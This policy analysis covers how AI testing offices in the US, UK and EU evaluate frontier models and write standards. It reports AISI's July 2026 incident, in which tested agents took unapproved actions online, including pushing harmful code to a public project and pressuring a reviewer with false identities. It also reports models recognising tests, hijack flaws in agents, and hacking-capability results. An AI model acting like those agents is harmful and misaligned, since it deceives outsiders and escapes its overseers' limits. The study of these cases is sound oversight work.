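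The process has a secret part and a voluntary part. The agencies maintain a classified method for measuring hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to join a framework under which they

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners";
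- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order's protections for companies include confidentiality, cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on how the government uses a model. It also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

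| Body | Role under Section 3 |
|---|---|
| NSA (Department of War) | Joint lead; its director decides on covered frontier models |
| Treasury | Joint lead |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Joint lead; its director advises the NSA's director |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted on the whole process; also advise the NSA's director |
| NIST, for the Commerce Secretary | Consulted on the process; not among the advisers named for the NSA director's decision |
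| CAISI | Not mentioned |

Formally, CAISI has only the role its parent agency gives it, and BGR found that even Commerce was added to the consultation late. In practice CAISI probably does more, since CNA reported in October that it played a role in the framework. Section 3 covers only hacking, so work on biological and chemical weapons still depends on CAISI's own agreements.

There is a good case for choosing the NSA, which knows far more about cyberattacks than any civilian office and can test in secret. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted this in a letter to the White House but asked it to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office (2026)). He read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, because the sentence that gives the director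 "such a determination" follows one that mentions both setting the threshold and sharing results.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, with government agencies still making the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since none are public. She accepts that an extra assessor would take time, which could be a real problem in a window of at most 30 days.

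### A voluntary framework that few people can read

A White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but said they would not release it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). It was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The thresholds could help an adversary, which is a reason to keep them secret, but that does not explain why the government also withheld the procedure. People in the industry told Semafor that companies the government had not briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the framework (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels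 industry concerns*, 2026).

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models, which developers keep under their own control. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can test these without permission after release, but by then the developer cannot take them back. The gap in ability between open and closed models is also fairly small. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

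It is unclear how voluntary the framework is in practice. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The government had already forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It let Mythos return on a limited basis only after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

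In July two people told CNBC that the government would now have to approve the companies' lists of early users, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases. Even if the official is right about the formal rules, a company that has seen the government take a rival's product offline has a strong reason to participate.

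### One evaluation from preparation to report

The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI began the work well before it had the model. Its staff had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that this would take a human 20 hours. The Straits Times reported that AISI's staff spent five months building the simulated network used in the evaluation published on 1 December.

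AISI did not say how many days it had access to Mythos Preview. Under the June order, which came later, American agencies would have up to 30. In that time, testers have to connect the model to their software, find a setup that brings out its best performance, and run each test several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Mythos Preview got ten attempts at The Last Ones, and each could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Running the attempts can take days. In a later exercise of 122 runs by seven models, the agents' recorded misbehaviour alone spanned four days.

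Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level problems in capture the flag, a simpler test in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden data. No model had solved any of these problems before April 2025.

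To interpret the results, evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it found a real solution, tried everything or failed because the question was faulty, according to IFP. Interpretation mattered when Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network, which represents an industrial site. The model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office systems, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

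AISI noted that the network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### What the results show

The AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer version of the same model and published its results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

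| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is more likely.

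AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months, which makes the general pace more credible.

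But AISI's test was running out of difficult tasks. It had only six that would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the budget on the simulated networks. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a figure.

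CAISI's best-known published results concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI could run these tests without an agreement because DeepSeek releases its models openly.

CAISI also works with companies on tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry test called DualChem, the first from a partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 expert questions on knowledge with both good and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have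 a harmful use. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

### Does CAISI find fewer flaws than AISI?

Transformer's comparison found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI, but it counted only public credit in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and testing. Developers choose which outside findings to include, subject to any confidentiality terms agreed with the tester. CAISI may have reported findings to developers that never appeared in system cards, particularly if it made them in classified tests.

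The timing of Transformer's comparison also matters, because it covered system cards for models from around June, the month when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Companies had credited CAISI before then. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent product. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

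CAISI can therefore find serious flaws, and the 2026 documents do not show that it stopped doing so. AISI may well have found more, given its larger budget and staff. A count of the flaws each office reported to developers, even without details, would be better evidence of this than system cards. For now, the record supports only the claim that AISI's work was more visible.

### Too little time and the wrong version

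The access period has to allow time for more than running the tests. If testers find a serious flaw on the 28th day of a 30-day window, the company has two days to fix it or must delay a planned release. A shorter window also favours tests the office already has, although a new model may need new ones. Models also improve while staff build those new tests. By AISI's figures, staff may need about five months to build one simulated network, and in that time the length of hacking task that models can complete roughly doubles.

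A testing agreement with one office does not give access to other agencies that need the model, and some of them do not get it in time. CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still did not have Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to IFP.

Testers may also get a different version from the one customers eventually use, because developers keep training and adjusting a model until its release and often afterwards. Mythos Preview improved between AISI's two tests but kept the same name. An office that had tested only the earlier version would have reported that no model could complete Cooling Tower, when one already could.

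Testing again after release is the obvious remedy, and CAISI's agreements have allowed it since 2024, but it takes staff time that a small office may prefer to spend on the next model. Published evaluations would be easier to judge if they always listed the model version, the days of access, the safeguards that were off and the token budget. AISI usually reports the token budget, but it did not report the days of access for Mythos Preview.

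### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, because the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. The true rate could be higher, since a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

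The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, with believable tasks and the tools a real user would have. Realism also helps measure hacking ability, because real attackers have internet access. But it gives an agent more ways to affect people outside the test, as AISI found in July 2026.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. Some of the agents it was testing had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 of these unapproved actions, in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs.

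In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a human reviewer to accept it. The reviewer refused. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also could not say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise, and its early analysis gave mixed results.

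Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI's choices made the behaviour possible. It had switched off the companies' filters and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI admitted it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

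The agents used the internet connection AISI had given them and did not break out of the secure environment that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI's monitoring was general network security, which detected the traffic only after the fact. Checking whether each agent had solved its task would also have missed the problem, which was what the agents did while working on it.

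The people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI, but no regulator is specifically responsible for inspecting its tests, and AISI ran this test, investigated it and wrote the public account. AISI also published its mistakes, told the software platform GitHub, contacted others affected and planned an independent review by METR, steps that an organisation protecting itself might have avoided. But METR, which has since agreed to assess OpenAI's systems as well, was still working out the review's scope with AISI. A parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office would be more independent, though neither has METR's technical knowledge.

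AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In the United States, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to such incidents in October, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

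These controls can lead the office to underestimate the danger, because an agent with restricted internet access may do worse than a criminal's unrestricted agent. Building a convincing copy of the internet inside a closed network would reduce this problem, but it would take engineers and months of preparation. AISI has more engineers and time than CAISI, yet it still left an old decision about risk in place for too long.

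## Writing standards and guidance

In its report on its July incident, AISI told other testers what had gone wrong, but the report did not oblige anyone to run tests differently. To turn such lessons into something others can follow, a public body has to write a standard or guidance. It usually begins with a request for information or a short concept paper, reads the replies and writes a draft. It then invites public comments, revises the text, sometimes through a second draft, and publishes a final version. The law generally requires American agencies to invite comments on binding rules. NIST's guidance is voluntary and mostly exempt from that requirement, but NIST invites comments anyway because companies are more likely to follow a document they helped to correct.

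Publishing guidance does not by itself change anyone's legal duties. Guidance can gain force through contracts, as when the Pentagon required defence contractors to meet NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. It can also gain force through legislation, such as a Texas law, in effect since January 2026, that gives companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization can also turn national guidance into a standard that buyers ask for in many countries. American law encourages this last route by requiring federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own.

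### American rules on gathering advice

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or companies outside government the same questions, even if answering is voluntary. The agency must take comments on its plan for 60 days, then submit it to the budget office and allow another 30 days for comments. Including preparation, approval often takes six to nine months. The Act protects the public from pointless or duplicate forms, which burden small firms most. But if CAISI wanted to send a dozen developers a questionnaire about their testing, approval could take so long that the models it covered would be out of date.

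General requests for comment are exempt, so CAISI relies on them. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked the public open questions and took replies for 60 days from 8 January. An AI agent is a model with software tools that let it act by itself. This route saved months, but NIST heard only from people who chose to reply. NIST also warned that it would post replies unedited on a public website, which gave companies a reason to leave out their most useful details.

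The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to give it collective advice. The agency must write a charter, balance the membership, announce meetings at least 15 days ahead and, with some exceptions, open them to the public. Congress wanted to stop agencies from taking private advice from a favoured few, which is a risk for an office that works closely with a handful of AI companies. Because of these rules, a new committee may need months to prepare for its first meeting, and its members cannot easily discuss trade secrets.

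Agencies can stay outside the Act by asking people for their individual views instead of a joint recommendation. NIST also runs an AI consortium whose members sign research agreements with it. According to ExecutiveGov, one of the consortium's task groups commented on the October practices for AI incidents. Such a group can start work sooner than a formal committee, but outsiders learn less about who argued for what.

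### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The law gave NIST two years to work on the framework, which is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists the steps. NIST published a request for information on 29 July 2021, held a workshop in October and issued a concept paper in December. It published two drafts in 2022, each with its own workshop, and released the framework on 26 January 2023.

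The process took almost 25 months and missed the legal deadline by 25 days. NIST took nearly seven of those months to put its first formal questions to the public, then extended the time for replies to 15 September (NIST, 2021). After that it kept to its timetable, having announced in December 2021 that it was aiming to finish in early 2023 (NIST, 2021).

NIST's framework groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It tells organisations to decide who is responsible for a risk and how to track it, but it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks before the framework came out, when the text was nearly finished. NIST left the framework unchanged and published a long companion document on generative AI in July 2024, 18 months after the framework's release. The general advice about responsibility was still usable, but the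 advice on particular risks had needed a supplement almost from the start.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act required the EU AI Office to have a code of practice for general-purpose models ready by 2 May 2025. The code explains how providers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting and began the work on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. The experts produced drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025.

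Drafting took a little over nine months and finished 69 days late. The duties took effect on 2 August, so companies had only 23 days with the final text, though they had seen three drafts. Drafting went faster than NIST's partly because a legal deadline was approaching and partly because the experts could settle the wording without a vote among national standards bodies.

The code still left some duties unclear. In October 2026, 15 months after the code's publication, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and checklist for the commitment that requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks. The analysis found that the measure defining these four roles most needed clarification. By then the Commission had been able to fine providers for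 almost three months.

The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then accepts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a regulator must start by assuming that a company following the standard meets the matching legal duty. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

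### The late European standards

Harmonised standards matter most for systems the AI Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. Their joint committee missed that deadline, and Euronews (2025) reported in April that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless updated its request with a deadline of August 2025, which the committee also missed.

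In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards organisations and the need for agreement within one of Europe's largest and most varied standards committees. Some requirements were also new, with no international standard to copy.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional steps that the boards of both organisations took in October 2025. Normally a working group drafts a standard, national members and the public comment on it in an "enquiry", and the members then hold a formal vote. The boards asked for a small group of experts already on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, with its comments held over for the next version. The target was the last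 quarter of 2026.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, the step that gives a standard its legal effect, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (in Spanish). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that EN 18286 covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must run. The other standards were still unfinished.

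The EU had already postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the law's recitals give late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

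The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to when the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so slow work by a standards committee can no longer postpone the law. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to show compliance without them, at greater cost and with less certainty.

### Writing time and the pace of models

AISI estimated from METR's results that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every 4.2 months. If that pace holds, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4.2) in *m* months. The table shows this factor for the time each document took.

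| Document | Start and finish | Months | Doublings at 4.2 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 to January 2023 | 25 | 6 | About 60 times |
| Code of Practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 | 2 | About 5 times |
| First harmonised standard | May 2023 to October 2026 | 41 | 10 | More than 800 times |
| Comment period for NIST's draft on measuring uplift | November 2026 to February 2027 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 times |

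The table applies the recent pace to a process of that length and does not show what happened at the time. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean roughly a twelvefold increase over the 25 months of NIST's work. Documents also do not become outdated at the same rate as models improve. A requirement to keep records and name a responsible manager, like those in EN 18286, applies equally to a model that can work for an hour and one that can work for a week. But a test with a fixed set of tasks can become useless within a year, as AISI found when Mythos Preview solved all of its longest tasks.

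### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, soon after its request for information on agent security. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three kinds of work: helping industry write standards and leading in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and researching agent security and identity. The initiative aims to help people trust agents and to let agents from different companies work together. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) states that NIST will write voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

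The first results were mostly consultations. CAISI planned listening sessions from April on what was holding back AI in particular industries. In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarised the replies on agent security. Commenters widely agreed that agents pose new threats, that these threats deter organisations from using agents, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help share information and promote standards.

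The most concrete product came on 27 October from a related project on agent identity at NIST's cybersecurity centre. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a NIST blog post, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary permissions that are easy to withdraw. It should also leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. These principles are directly relevant to AISI's July incident, in which one agent left accounts that later agents used.

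The principles appeared less than nine months after a February concept paper and drew on more than 600 responses to it. NIST acknowledges that current technology cannot satisfy all of them, and the full practice guide is not yet finished. After ten months, the initiative had produced useful advice but no finished standard that an auditor could check a company against.

### The international network

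In 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for comparing tests. They first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

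The network's main work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages and, in July 2025, agents, including their hacking ability and tendency to leak sensitive information. The purpose was to improve testing methods, because two offices can get different scores from the same model if they word the instructions or mark the answers differently.

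Members can share methods more easily than rules. The EU AI Office enforces a law, while CAISI has orders to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, so they are unlikely to agree on how much danger to allow from a model, but they can still agree on how to measure it. Shared software also helps. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, for free in May 2024, and METR has since moved its own tests of task length onto it, although no committee voted to make Inspect a standard and no treaty requires its use.

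### Consensus against speed

Supporters of the slow process argue that people accept a standard more readily if they had a say in it, and that wide review catches mistakes. The replies to CAISI's request give this some support. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that the most common suggestion, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to add material on agents to NIST's existing frameworks instead of starting afresh. But this also suits large companies that have already paid to follow those frameworks, so it is better evidence that the frameworks are familiar than that they are good.

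Several members of the European committee made the same case against the October 2025 shortcuts. According to the law firm CMS, they warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the measures were exceptional and temporary.

A long drafting process can still be closed to outsiders. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, built a public tracker of the European drafts because following them had previously required access to committee meetings or scraps of their minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee drafting the standards came from companies or consultancies. A dispute over the committee's transparency and mix of experts led to an inquiry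 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Small groups that cannot spare an expert for three years of meetings may have more influence over a short, public consultation.

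Critics of slow guidance point out that new models arrive while officials are still consulting. One, quoted on longform.social in early 2026, complained that generative AI had emerged and spread while NIST wrote its risk framework, and that NIST was now responding to AI agents with more requests for input and listening sessions. The EU's experience gives the complaint more weight. The EU wrote its code for general-purpose models quickly, and it was ready just in time for the duties on those models to begin. Slow work on standards for high-risk systems helped to delay the duties on those systems by 16 months, or by a year for AI in regulated products.

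NIST has worked on both slow and quick guidance for AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop of more than 400 people and a plan to revise NIST's main handbook on responding to cyberattacks, possibly with a new part on AI that misbehaves without an attacker. While that longer work went on, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices in October, about five months after the workshop. IFP had estimated that even with $26 million a year, CAISI could not build AI incident response into industry standards, but it was able to issue short guidance with two larger agencies.

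Guidance issued quickly may never be finished. NIST's guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models reached a second draft in January 2025, and a year later CAISI was still citing that draft. Companies may hesitate to spend money following a draft that could change.

The choice between speed and fuller consultation depends mostly on the consequences of an error. An office can correct a voluntary practice the following month, with little harm done. An error in a harmonised standard is more serious, because a company that follows it gains legal protection while the error lasts. The evidence therefore favours publishing test methods and incident advice quickly, with a revision date set in advance, and consulting more fully on documents used to decide whether a company has obeyed the law. Even a text reached by consensus can face political pressure. NIST's risk framework had gone through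 four rounds of public comment, but the White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### Finding out whether anyone uses a standard

When the EU's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that more than 180 organisations had committed to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Signatures are easy to count, but they measure only how many firms made a promise. A better check would be to test whether images from those firms' products carry the machine-readable mark that the rules require.

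When guidance has no signatories, references to it in contracts, laws and inspectors' manuals are better evidence of its influence than downloads or praise. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to comment early on NIST's work on AI agents, before it influenced procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. If contracts start to require agents with traceable identities, NIST's principles will have had an effect even if no company mentions them.

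CAISI asked in its request for information how widely developers had adopted existing security guidelines, but voluntary replies cannot give a reliable adoption rate. A proper survey would probably need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Companies' own claims are not enough either. Defence contractors had to meet NIST's security requirements by the end of 2017, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the contractors it audited were not applying them consistently. The Pentagon has since created a programme in which outside assessors check many of these firms.

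## Publishing findings and staying independent

AISI and CAISI cannot order a company to fix a model, so their influence comes mainly from their findings. Publishing a result can lead customers to choose another product, legislators to ask questions, and network defenders to patch their systems sooner. In a letter his office released in June 2026, Senator Ted Budd gave the example of CAISI publishing the security flaws it found in DeepSeek's models, so American businesses could avoid them. Publication also lets outsiders catch an office's mistakes, particularly when the model is open and they can repeat the test.

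An unpublished result can influence only the officials who receive it. For example, no outsider could ask why CAISI's test had so little effect on the Mythos and Fable decisions.

### Who can hold back a result

Political superiors can block publication most easily because they control the office's staff and website, and no law gives AISI or CAISI a right to publish against their wishes. They can also order a delay without announcing it, so the public may never learn that a report exists.

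Companies have influence over what an office publishes because they lend it the models. They want to protect trade secrets, and a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. The text of CAISI's agreements is not public, so it is unclear whether a company may read a report before publication or ask for changes. The EU AI Office can demand information, but the AI Act obliges it to protect the trade secrets it obtains.

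Security agencies can classify a result, which can make it a crime for staff to disclose it. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI testing made the government's method for measuring hacking ability classified. NIST's published task list for CAISI gives the office the lead only on "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, so it may have little say over the most serious findings. A 2009 executive order forbids classifying information to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. But outsiders who suspect a violation usually cannot see the document, and the government itself hears most complaints.

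### CAISI's reports before June 2026

In late 2024, CAISI, then under its first name, published reports with AISI on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. After the change of president, its detailed model reports dealt mainly with Chinese systems. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", covering censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions.

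CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek found that the Chinese company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese state narratives as the American models in the comparison, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated the model, which Moonshot AI released that November, as the most capable from China at that point, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

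These reports suited the administration because they favoured American products. Their findings may still be right, and anyone could download the models and repeat many of the tests. But the reports are poor evidence of whether CAISI could have published an unwelcome finding about an American company.

### The order to stop publishing

Later in May, the announcement of CAISI's three new testing agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the executive order.

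The same article, from 9 June, revealed that a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally. The article relied on unnamed sources, some of whom thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Some officials also resented the order for giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor explained the halt, but said the whole administration was working closely together.

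In the same week as the order, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI with more money and responsibilities. It had also argued privately for preserving the office's power. Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June. He accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure but argued that open findings help other researchers and that public comparisons with Chinese models help the United States compete.

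On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of the web page and the departures of CAISI's two directors. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, coverage that the AI Action Plan had specifically called for. He set a deadline of 1 September. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the office.

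### The reports that continued

The office published some research after the June order, so the Associated Press story that ABC News published on 8 November was too broad in saying it had stopped. As of 24 November, NIST's news list for the office included the October practices for AI incidents and assessments of three Chinese models released after the June order: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The list, which may be incomplete, showed no report on an American model from the same months.

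NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much CAISI could still publish. It appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for letting anyone download the model. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

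Network defenders could use all of this, but the text calls the stronger models only "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", whereas the 2025 DeepSeek report named the American models it used. The order therefore seems to have affected some subjects more than others. Its effect on American models is hard to measure because the list shows no full report on one since 2024, although CAISI had plenty of material from its dozens of earlier evaluations.

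### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed report could help attackers by revealing which model to steal, how to get round its safeguards and which steps in building a weapon the model helps with. Developers could also aim for a score just below a published threshold. Defenders need time to repair a flaw before others learn of it, and companies may be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if they know the results will stay private.

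Pentagon officials made a related argument in 2026, when the department's weapons-testing office took its public reports offline. According to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine such material into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. The same argument could apply to AI evaluations, because several harmless results may reveal more together than separately. But it would justify withholding almost any publication, so it gives officials no clear point at which to stop.

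These arguments justify withholding attack methods and sometimes delaying a report, but they are weaker grounds for withholding a score or the government's procedure for judging models. CBS News reported that under the federal testing framework, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that a company took part.

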